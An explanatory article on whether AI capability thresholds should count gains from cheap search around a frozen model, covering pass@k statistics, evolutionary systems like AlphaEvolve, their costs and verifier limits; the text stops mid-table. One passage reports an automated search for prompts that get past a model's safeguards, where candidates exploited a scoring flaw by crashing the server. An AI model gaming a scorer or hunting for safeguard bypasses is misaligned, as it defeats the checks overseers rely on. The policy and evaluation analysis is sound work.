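# Should AI capability thresholds count gains from cheap external search around a frozen model?

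## Capability thresholds and search around a frozen model

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs stronger safeguards. AI developers set these thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies that also set out what the company will do when a model crosses one. Before releasing a model, the developer tests it against the thresholds to decide how much protection it needs. After release, other people can build a program that asks the model for many attempts at a problem, scores them, and prompts the model with the best ones to get better attempts. The model doesn't change, but the combination may solve problems that the model failed in the developer's tests. Developers and regulators therefore have to decide whether a threshold should count such gains and, if so, which ones.

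### What thresholds are for

Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies had their own by mid-2025. Both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found agreement forming on three areas of danger: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act on their own against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves.

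Under each framework, if a model has a listed ability, the developer examines the risk more closely and strengthens its protections. Setting this threshold in advance helps the developer avoid building costly safeguards too early or noticing too late that it needed them. The developer then uses a separate threshold for release, judging whether the new safeguards reduce the risk enough. Ability is only a proxy for risk, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges, but it is more closely linked to risk than the amount of computing used in training.

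In September 2026, OpenAI described its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity as part of its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's maker) of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention. It also reaches the threshold if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets. Both conditions refer to what "the model" can do, without specifying a number of attempts or a budget.

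Developers test models before release because they cannot always undo a release. The clearest case is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's output. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that nobody can recall such a model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is watching. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can still tighten access later, though perhaps only after some harm.

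### What a test measures

Nobody can test a set of weights by itself. An evaluator first has to put the model inside code, which developers call a scaffold, that gives it instructions, tools, memory and a way of working. The evaluator also chooses how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use and whether it is told when an answer is wrong. Elicitation is the effort put into these choices to get the model to perform as well as it can. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, says that a claim about a model's capabilities that leaves out the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

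Test conditions matter much more for some tasks than for others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran six models through five sets of problems with one shared scaffold and much larger token budgets than usual. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased the success rate by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the figure rests on twelve problems and its spread was nearly as large as the gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added 0.3 points. Letting the models submit again after a first answer helped everywhere, by 6.4 to 17.3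 points. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability as a curve over the amount of computing used, rather than as a single score.

### Search, fine-tuning and new training

A frozen model is a trained model whose weights do not change while people use it. External search is a program outside the model that prompts it for many candidate solutions, scores them, and uses the best ones to prompt the model for better ones. In the simplest version, the program prompts the model repeatedly until a solution works. The part that scores the solutions is the verifier, which may be a test program, a simulator, a physical experiment or a person.

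How much search adds depends largely on the verifier. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submission added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when they did not. A program with no verifier can take a vote among the answers, but this often fails because a majority vote is wrong on every task that most of the voters get wrong, as Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) show in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. In their experiment with 30 agents from one model family, there were 23 programming tasks out of 55 on which most of the agents failed.

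Three cases mark out the boundary of the subject.

- **Search around a frozen model.** The weights are the same before and after. Whatever improvement appears comes from additional attempts, better instructions, tools, selection or a better scaffold.
- **Fine-tuning.** Someone trains the existing model further on additional data. The weights change, and the result is a different model, even if it differs only slightly from the original.
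- **Training a new model.** Someone starts from the beginning. For a leading system this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

One attacker may well use more than one of these. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) studied five ways to improve a hacking agent built on an open-weight model. Four leave the weights unchanged: sampling more attempts, allowing more steps in each attempt, rewriting the prompt after a failure, and having the model redesign its own workflow. The fifth is fine-tuning. The researchers trained the model on 33 of the agent's successful attempts at practice tasks, and it improved on tasks outside the practice set. Fine-tuning falls outside search as defined here, even though the attacker, goal and verifier were the same for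 all five methods. With less than $36 of computing, the best method raised the agent's success rate by more than 40 percent over its starting level.

The older term "post-training enhancement" covers methods on both sides of this boundary, because it includes any method that raises performance after initial training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which summarises a 2023 survey, groups prompting, scaffolding and choosing between candidate solutions with better data for fine-tuning. A figure for post-training enhancements in general therefore doesn't measure the gains from search alone.

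A few cases are close to the boundary between search around a frozen model and changes to the model itself. Some systems update their weights while they work on a problem, which looks like search from the outside but counts as fine-tuning because the model is no longer frozen. Rewriting the scaffold is harder to classify. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues place it between additional search and retraining. Additional search inside a fixed setup has diminishing returns because the set of reachable solutions stays the same, but a new scaffold may enlarge that set. In their example, a coding agent writes a script for running tests in isolation and can then check repairs that it couldn't check before. They have proposed an experiment to measure this effect but have not run it, so the size of the effect is unknown. If they are right, an auditor who looks only for changes in the weights will miss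 the effect. Gains from a rewritten scaffold still count as gains around a frozen model.

A model can also get help from another model. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) describes stronger models that write scaffolds for weaker ones, often by moving part of the work into ordinary code. The weaker model's scores go up while its weights stay fixed, but some of the problem-solving happens outside it. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments because such help makes it harder to tell how much of the risk comes from the model itself.

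### A puzzle solved once in a hundred attempts

Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts a list under some awkward restriction. Each attempt costs one cent and has a 1 in 100 chance of producing a correct program, independent of the other attempts. Someone writes a short script that requests a program, runs it against a set of tests, and repeats until one passes.

The usual measure here is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

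pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 the results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Most the script can spend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $0.01 |
| 10 | 10% | $0.10 |
| 100 | 63% | $1.00 |
| 300 | 95% | $3.00 |
| 500 | 99% | $5.00 |

On average the script needs 100 attempts and spends a dollar. An evaluator who does not know p has to estimate it from a limited number of runs and could easily miss the ability. With twelve runs, the default Wei and colleagues used, there is an 89 percent chance of seeing no success. The standard estimate of pass@k from n runs with c successes is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. When c is zero, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, so the evaluator would record that the model cannot solve the puzzle.

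The calculation assumes that a verifier can recognise a correct program, as the tests do here, and that every attempt has the same small chance of success. These assumptions often fail on real tasks. If the model instead tries a hundred different puzzles once each and solves one, it also scores 1 percent. But it may always solve that puzzle and never solve the other ninety-nine, in which case repetition gains nothing.

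One can reasonably argue either way about whether the model "has" the ability to solve the puzzle. The model wrote every line of the working program, and the script only ran tests and asked again. But a person who asks once will almost always get a broken program, and without the tests nobody could pick out the good one among a hundred. Even a careful definition does not settle the question. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five independent runs. If each run allows one submission, the invented model would meet this standard about once in a thousand times. Their protocol allows up to 999 submissions per run, and with correctness feedback and enough tokens, the same model would then pass almost every time.

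### The question and its possible answers

"Does the model have the ability?" therefore has no answer until someone fixes the conditions. For a threshold, four things need fixing.

The gains from search depend on the attacker, since a state intelligence service and a criminal with a laptop can build very different search programs. Evaluators therefore design a test around a reference attacker, an assumed user with a stated skill level, budget, amount of time and kind of access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to match their elicitation effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve.

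Solving the puzzle costs $1 on average if each attempt costs a cent, and $5,000 if each attempt costs $50. Epoch AI found that the one-time cost of post-training enhancements was always less than a tenth of the cost of initial training, and often less than a thousandth, but that the cost of running the model rose up to about a hundredfold in some cases. It measured the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Typical gains were between 5 and 30.

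A developer can test only with the methods it has. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model may fail an assessment with today's tools and pass it with later ones. A threshold could count gains available on the day of release, gains that experts can foresee on that day, or gains discovered at any time while the model remains in use.

Whether a gain from search counts depends on the threshold. The gain might bear on whether the model has reached a dangerous level of ability, or only on the later judgement of whether its safeguards are sufficient. Some laws set thresholds by the amount of computing used in training, which search does not change.

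The full question is which improvements that leave a model's weights unchanged should count as part of its ability when a developer or regulator decides whether it has reached a threshold. An answer also has to specify which attackers to consider, the maximum cost, and the date by which the methods must be known. There are four main answers.

One option is to count none of the gains from external search. The threshold then applies to the model in a standard scaffold with a small, fixed number of attempts, so the puzzle model scores 1 percent. Whatever someone later achieves by building a search program is that person's responsibility, and other rules may cover it.

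A capability threshold can count gains from search methods that a reference attacker could afford and that experts know of or can reasonably expect. The evaluator gives the model those methods and measures the result. The puzzle model scores 99 percent if the attacker has five dollars and the tests, but much lower if no one has a verifier.

One option is to apply the threshold to the most that anyone could get out of the frozen model, with any budget and any scaffold. The puzzle would then count as within the model's ability, even if the model had only a one-in-a-million chance of solving it on each attempt.

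One option is to regulate the combined system, applying the threshold, or a duty that replaces it, to the model together with its search program. Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* for moving regulation in this direction, from the training run to the use of the model, because so much capability now appears only during use. The duty could then fall on any of several parties Ansari distinguishes: the developer who trains the model, the company that runs it for customers, the user who sends requests, and whoever fine-tunes it or builds a scaffold around it. In the puzzle, the author of the script would bear some responsibility, and the company that sold the hundred attempts might too.

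## How the search works, what it has found and what it costs

The script in the sorting puzzle discarded each failed program and sent the same prompt again. An evolutionary search keeps earlier programs and their scores, and puts some of them into the next prompt for the model to improve. This helps most on tasks with degrees of success, unlike the puzzle, where a program either passed or failed. For example, one arrangement of circles in a square can be slightly better than another, and the search can build on the better one. The best-known results from search around a frozen model come from evolutionary searches.

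### The search loop

A person first writes a seed program and a scoring function. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, the seed can be very crude, even a function that returns a constant, as long as it runs. The person marks the parts that the model may change. The scoring function runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, higher for better programs. A controlling program then repeats the steps that *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes as follows.

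1. The controller picks a parent from the archive of earlier programs, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It writes a prompt containing these programs, their scores and any background that the person supplied.
3. The model proposes a change to the parent, usually by citing a block of code and writing a replacement for it.
4. The controller applies the change and runs the scoring function on the result. It may start with easy tests and drop a candidate that does badly on them.
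5. It stores the new program and its score in the archive, then returns to the first step.

AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of samples from the model. The weights don't change, and only what the controller puts into the prompt carries over from one call to the next.

Much depends on how the controller picks parents. If it always picks the best program so far, the search may get stuck on one idea, and if it picks at random it wastes calls on poor programs. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, describe a compromise that ranks the programs by score and picks the one with rank r_i with probability

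p_i = r_i^(−α) / Σ_j r_j^(−α).

When α is 0, every program has the same chance of being chosen. When α is 1 and the archive holds three programs, their chances are 55, 27 and 18 percent. As α grows, the best program is chosen nearly every time. In a test on packing circles, always choosing the best program gave fast early progress that soon levelled off, while results kept improving under a rule that favoured programs with high scores and few descendants.

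Many systems also divide the archive into separate populations called islands. In a single population, one good early program can quickly become the ancestor of nearly all the others, and the search then explores variations on one idea. Islands develop separately, so they may pursue different ideas, and the controller occasionally copies good programs from one island to another. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built CodeEvolve, an open-source system described in *CODEEVOLVE*. In this system, a program can migrate only once and an island's best program never migrates, which stops one program from taking over every island. CodeEvolve also sorts programs into a grid by features such as running time and keeps the best one in each cell, so an unusual program can survive even when a more ordinary one scores higher. Assumpção and colleagues found that their results came from the interaction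 of such parts rather than from any one of them, so it is hard to say how much the islands add by themselves.

The evolved program can be one that searches for the answer. In most of the experiments in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), each candidate was a small search program with a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far. One slow, expensive call to the model could set off a cheap computation that tried millions of objects. Much of the search therefore ran in ordinary code that the model had written.

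### What Google DeepMind's systems found

Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, in 2023. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, could spend at most 20 minutes on one processor scoring each candidate, and used millions of samples from small models. It produced new solutions to the cap set problem, a question about how large a set of points can be if no three lie on a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines and spend hours scoring a candidate.

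AlphaEvolve's most famous result concerns matrix multiplication. The schoolbook method for two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for complex numbers. The reduction grows with size because a computer can treat a large matrix as a 4×4 matrix of blocks and apply the method again to multiply the blocks. The number of multiplications for n×n matrices then grows as about n^2.792 instead of n^2.807. Earlier methods with fewer than 49 multiplications either can't be repeated on blocks or work only in arithmetic with two elements.

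To find the 48-multiplication method, the model rewrote a standard numerical optimiser that Novikov and colleagues had given the system to look for such methods. After 15 successive changes to how it started, added noise and penalised bad solutions, the optimiser found the method. The scoring function checked solutions exactly by rounding every entry to a whole or half number and testing whether the method still worked. Across more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in about 20 percent.

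Google also used the system on its own computers. One task was to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres so that a machine doesn't run out of memory while its processors sit idle. A simulator scored each candidate rule using records of past workloads. The winning rule is a few lines long, and it recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity once it was installed across the company's data centres. A second search sped up an operation used in training Gemini, Google's main model, by 23 percent on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent. The search took days, while engineers had previously spent months on this kind of tuning.

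Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, adds results from a wider range of users. A search for better computer cache rules took two days instead of months. Another search raised the share of cases in which a trained network found a workable solution to a power-grid problem from 14 percent to over 88 percent. The payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The update lists neither costs nor failed attempts, so it shows how widely the method applies but not how often a search is worth its cost.

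Georgiev and colleagues give a fuller record because they also report failures. They ran AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short of published results in some. They judge that it works best when the necessary ideas already exist but nobody has had time to find the right combination, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. If this holds outside mathematics, search will add most to tasks that a patient, skilled person could do.

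Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time to see which ones matter. In one version, the model received the original seed program every time, which turns the search into repeated sampling. In others, they took the background out of the prompt, used only one small model, or let the model change only one function. Each removal gave worse results for the same amount of computing. They tested this on only two problems, and the full system had already set records on both, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks.

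### What outsiders built

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, but within months other groups had written their own versions. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is designed to use fewer samples. It discards candidates that are almost identical to earlier ones before scoring them, and it shifts its calls towards whichever models have recently produced improvements. It was tested on a problem AlphaEvolve had also tackled, fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. After 150 samples it found a very slightly better arrangement, raising the sum from 2.63586 to 2.63598. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) puts the cost of the run at about $12.

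In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to fill grids with zeros and ones. The aim is to fit in as many ones as possible so that no three rows and three columns meet only in ones. For three grid sizes the search reached the known upper limit, which settled the exact answer for the first time. For another 41 sizes it gave the first explicit lower bounds. It also reproduced the known answer for four of seven grids but missed it for the other three.

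Assumpção and colleagues ran CodeEvolve with Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model, and beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on both problems that involve packing circles into a square. Using Qwen cost roughly a tenth as much as using a group of closed commercial models, and no company could have cut off access by closing an account. CodeEvolve's best results with any model matched or beat AlphaEvolve's on five of nine problems.

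The most recent of these systems, *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026), released in October, instead assigns each island to an agent that keeps one long conversation going. Between submissions, the agent writes and runs its own experiments on the program. Peng and colleagues had three inexpensive models design rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. On a standard set of test cases, the evolved rules used on average 2.9 to 4.1 percent more bins than the theoretical minimum, depending on the model, compared with 5.3 percent more for the rule FunSearch had found. The price of beating FunSearch's rule thus fell to a few dollars in about three years.

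The table gives the size and cost of the runs that have a dollar figure. The costs cover only calls to the models.

| System and task | Models | Candidates scored | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve, packing circles | Several commercial models | 150 | About $12 | Beat AlphaEvolve's arrangement |
| OpenEvolve, filling grids | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4.6 | 300 or more per grid | $15 to $30 per grid | 3 exact answers, 41 new lower bounds |
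| AgenticEvolve, packing bins | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Qwen3.8-Flash | 90 per run | $1.08 to $4.48 per run | Beat FunSearch's rule |
| AgenticEvolve, finding 12 equations from data | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 316 in total | $6.54 in total | Recovered 11 equations |

Two other systems, ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover, often appear in the same comparisons but count as fine-tuning because they train the model during the search. ThetaEvolve does much better than CodeEvolve on one family of mathematical inequalities, but treating that difference as a gain from search would overstate what a frozen model can do.

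### What "cheap" leaves out

The total cost of a search has three parts. If H is the cost of the human work, N the number of candidates, m the cost of the model calls for each candidate and s the cost of scoring it, then

total cost = H + N × (m + s).

The figures in the table are N × m. For ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing search, m was about eight cents. Even this part of the cost can be higher than the table shows, because people usually try several versions of a search before the one they report. Bhan and colleagues chose their schedule of models after earlier experiments. At $15 to $30 per grid, their 51 grids would have cost $765 to $1,530. Georgiev and colleagues got good results sooner when they ran more copies of the search in parallel, but they used more calls in total.

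Scoring candidates may cost far more than calling the model. For circle packing, the scoring cost s is close to zero, since a computer can instantly check whether any circles overlap. When the candidate is a scaffold for another model, scoring means running that model on a set of test questions, which Gideoni and colleagues put at $1 to $10 per candidate. They cite one earlier search that cost $300 for about 50 scaffolds. Lange and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve for only 30 steps on a problem where each candidate required training a small language model. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on one candidate. A thousand such candidates would take 100,000 hours, or $100,000 at an assumed price of a dollar an hour, and the model calls would add little to that. Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need manual experiments.

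The human work is the hardest part to estimate. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours, on average, to set up a problem, but their team included leading mathematicians, and the problems had clear definitions. They found that an expert in the subject always got much better results than a non-expert. In one case, the system searched for small sets of points with a certain geometric property inside a grid of q² points. Without hints, it only found sets of size q² minus a multiple of q log q. When the researchers told it that much smaller sets were possible for large q, with sizes close to q² − q^(3/2), but not how to build them, it soon began to find such sets.

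Gideoni and colleagues measured the same effect on ShinkaEvolve. Its standard prompt for packing circles contains expert advice, such as placing larger circles at the centre and using a particular optimisation library. The system reached its best result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a bare description of the problem. A better statement of the problem helped even more. On one inequality, AlphaEvolve and all the cheaper methods improved the best known value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem themselves so that the search could cover a larger class of functions, and every method they tried reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large.

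The search takes even more work when a task's measurements are noisy. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. One large run produced about 2,500 designs and closed about half the gap between the starting design and the best performance they thought possible. Their process was to build a scoring environment, try a short search, check the results on measures the search had not used, work out why those measures lagged behind, and start again with a larger search. They report "a large overhead" in this work. Some designs scored well only because of the random numbers they started from, so part of the apparent progress was luck.

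They also had to stop the search from exploiting mistakes in the scoring. In a related experiment, AlphaEvolve looked for prompts that would get past a model's safeguards. Some candidates were so long that they crashed the server, and they scored well because the scoring function counted a missing answer as a success. Georgiev and colleagues found similar loopholes in mathematics, where a function that checked a condition only at certain points would give high scores to objects that broke it between those points. A searcher who can't recognise such errors ends up with useless results that score well.

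The cost of model calls is a poor guide to who can run a useful search. Someone who has a good scoring function, or can download one, may need only a few dollars, but building one takes expertise, time and perhaps a lot of computing. Once one search has succeeded, later users need less expertise and time because they can copy the set-up. Bhan and colleagues, for example, based their scoring on a method that other researchers had developed for a different problem with AlphaEvolve.

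### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

If asking a model repeatedly works as well as evolution, anyone who can write a short script already has most of the benefit. Gideoni and colleagues tested this by comparing specialised systems with two much simpler methods. Plain sampling asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch, puts a random selection of the programs that ran without errors into the next prompt, regardless of their scores, and repeats. Both methods had the same budget as the specialised system they were compared with. That system was ShinkaEvolve on the first two sets of tasks below and AIDE, which was built for machine-learning competitions, on the third.

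| Tasks | Limit for each method | Plain sampling level or ahead | Sequential sampling level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems | $20 per problem | 4 | 6 |
| 10 programming contests | 50 programs per problem | 8 | 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours per competition | 2 | 6 |

Sequential sampling was competitive everywhere, which suggests that showing the model some earlier programs matters more than choosing them cleverly. Plain sampling did less well. On the mathematical problems it won twice, tied twice and lost five times, though some of the losses were very small, such as 0.3811 against 0.3810. It was clearly worse in the machine-learning competitions. Because the comparison cost more than $70 per problem, ShinkaEvolve was run only once on each mathematical problem, so luck may have affected individual results.

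Other experiments favour evolution more strongly. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) describes a search for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity between services. Every method used the same small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and had 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Evolution kept finding better programs as the proposals went on, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. The versions of AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve that always started from the seed program also did worse than the full systems. The choice of model may be one reason for the disagreement. Gideoni and colleagues gave their simple methods Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model in 2025, and a stronger model may write good programs at the first attempt more often. But the tasks also differed, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

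All these comparisons involve small budgets, and results on at least one problem show that a $20 test can fall far short of what the same approach achieves with more resources. The task is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one in eleven dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593, one more than the previous record. With $20, ShinkaEvolve reached 402 and both simple methods reached 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the difference can't be credited to its search method.

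Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, help explain why simple methods perform well. They recorded 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four systems, five models and 16 tasks, and classified every change to a program. The most common change was to a number, such as a step size or loop length. Structural changes were more likely to raise the score but much rarer. About 30 percent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines that had earlier been removed from the same family of programs. The winning program was typically only four to six generations from the seed, and most steps went into branches that contributed nothing to it.

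They then tested how much of the gain an ordinary optimiser could have produced. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks, kept the structure fixed, and used a standard statistical method to adjust the numbers over 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. The later part of these searches was therefore mostly an inefficient way of tuning numbers. The earlier part still mattered because it found the program structure that the optimiser started from.

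A single run also doesn't reliably show what a search can do. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run had found a new best program and, for each, sent the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, and the typical new one got 76 percent of the original score. On programming contests, where hidden tests decide the result, two of the four systems often improved their public score while getting worse on the hidden tests. In one contest, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

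The choice of search system therefore seems to matter less for a threshold than the scoring function, how the problem is stated and the size of the budget. A rule that covered only sophisticated evolutionary software would miss a person using a simple loop and a good scoring function. An evaluator who used only independent attempts would also miss some of the gains from search, at least on tasks where models build on earlier work.

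### Search and stronger models

It is less clear whether search adds more or less as models improve. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, but AlphaEvolve performed better as its underlying model improved. Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. On one fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, and it beat the best published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate solutions. Bhan and colleagues similarly found that cheap models could design a first program but that stronger ones were needed to get close to the limit.

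These results are scores with search, but applying a threshold also requires knowing the gain over the same model's score without search. A stronger model can score higher with search yet gain less from it. For example, search might raise a weak model from 20 to 50 percent on some test, a gain of 30 points, and a strong one from 60 to 80 percent, a gain of 20. Finding out how the gain varies with model strength would require running models of different strengths on the same tasks, with and without the same search. No such experiment on evolutionary search appears to exist. The experiments described here also mostly used models from 2025 or inexpensive ones from 2026, so they provide little evidence about the strongest models now available.

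In AgenticEvolve, much of the trying and checking moved from the outer loop into the agent's own conversation. In the equation task, each agent could submit up to 333 candidates, but 33 of the 36 agents stopped after between 2 and 21 because they had already tested their ideas in their own experiments. An older system without such experiments scored 12,000 candidates on the same equations, cost $111 and recovered three of the equations. When Peng and colleagues removed only the experiments from AgenticEvolve, it did no better than OpenEvolve at designing rules for packing bins and scheduling jobs. If stronger models continue in this direction, the outer loop may add less, and a test that lets the model run code will already include part of what used to count as a gain from search.

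## Which dangerous tasks search can improve

Search helps when a task has a fast, cheap and accurate verifier, allows retries after a failure, and offers some chance of success on each attempt. Few dangerous tasks have all of these features. By contrast, packing circles into a square suits search almost perfectly, because a computer scores each arrangement instantly and without error, a bad arrangement does no harm, and models often propose a program slightly better than the last one.

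### Why averages rise more slowly than single tasks

For a single task, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, as in the sorting puzzle. Each attempt multiplies the chance of failure by 1 − p, so that chance falls exponentially with k.

If a model has no chance of solving a task on a single attempt, more attempts won't help. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave eight models from the Pythia family 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set of programming contests, and none of them solved any. But a run of failures doesn't prove that the chance of success is zero. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that the usual standard error is also zero when every attempt fails, so the result looks more certain than it is.

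Most of the models that Brown and colleagues tested did gain from repetition. On a set of real software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, solved 15.9 percent with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt. On the programming contests, a small model called Gemma-2B went from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent with 10,000 attempts. The share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts, which Brown and colleagues call coverage, roughly followed the curve

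coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative constants fitted to each model and set of tasks. This is a form of power law, and it rises much more slowly than the formula for a single task.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They used the Pythia models' attempts at 128 mathematics problems and confirmed that the failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more attempts. The average fell more slowly because a few problems had tiny values of p and stayed unsolved long after the rest. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of problems, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10 percent after 9 attempts and 1 percent after 99. For a single problem with p = 0.5, the chance of failure after 9 attempts is only 0.2 percent. Schaeffer and colleagues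 proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law only if the number of very hard problems also follows a power law as p approaches zero.

The gap can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a mathematics problem 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96 percent of them. The real figure is 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Combining it with a second model, Gemma-7B, would have added 5 percentage points if their failures were independent, but it added only 1.6 because the two tend to fail on the same problems.

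Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that fitting a power law to a small sample of attempts gives poor predictions of the success rate over many attempts. They get better predictions by estimating how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies across problems and by making more attempts at the hardest ones. Their method assumes that p stays fixed from one attempt to the next, so it doesn't cover evolutionary search or other methods that learn from earlier attempts.

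A benchmark average is therefore a poor predictor of success for an attacker with one goal, who may succeed quickly or never, depending on p for that task. An attacker who would accept any of a hundred goals needs to achieve only the easiest one.

### What a faulty verifier does

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of the model's attempts is correct, but someone still has to identify the correct attempt. When Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct mathematics problems, coverage rose from 82.9 percent with 100 attempts to 98.4 percent with 10,000. When they chose the answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the same increase in attempts raised the success rate only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent at best.

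Suppose 1 percent of a model's answers are right, and a verifier accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier accepts 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it accepts are right. Drawing twice as many answers doubles both numbers but leaves the proportion unchanged.

Iyengar derives the exact chance of success for a searcher who draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random. If the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, then

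chance of success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = t × p and s = t × p + f × (1 − p).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the result can't exceed it, however large N is. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. With p = 1 percent and t = 1, the formula gives these results.

| Answers drawn | No wrong answers accepted | 0.1% accepted | 1% accepted | 10% accepted |
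|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 44% | 9% |
| 300 | 95% | 88% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 91% | 50% | 9% |

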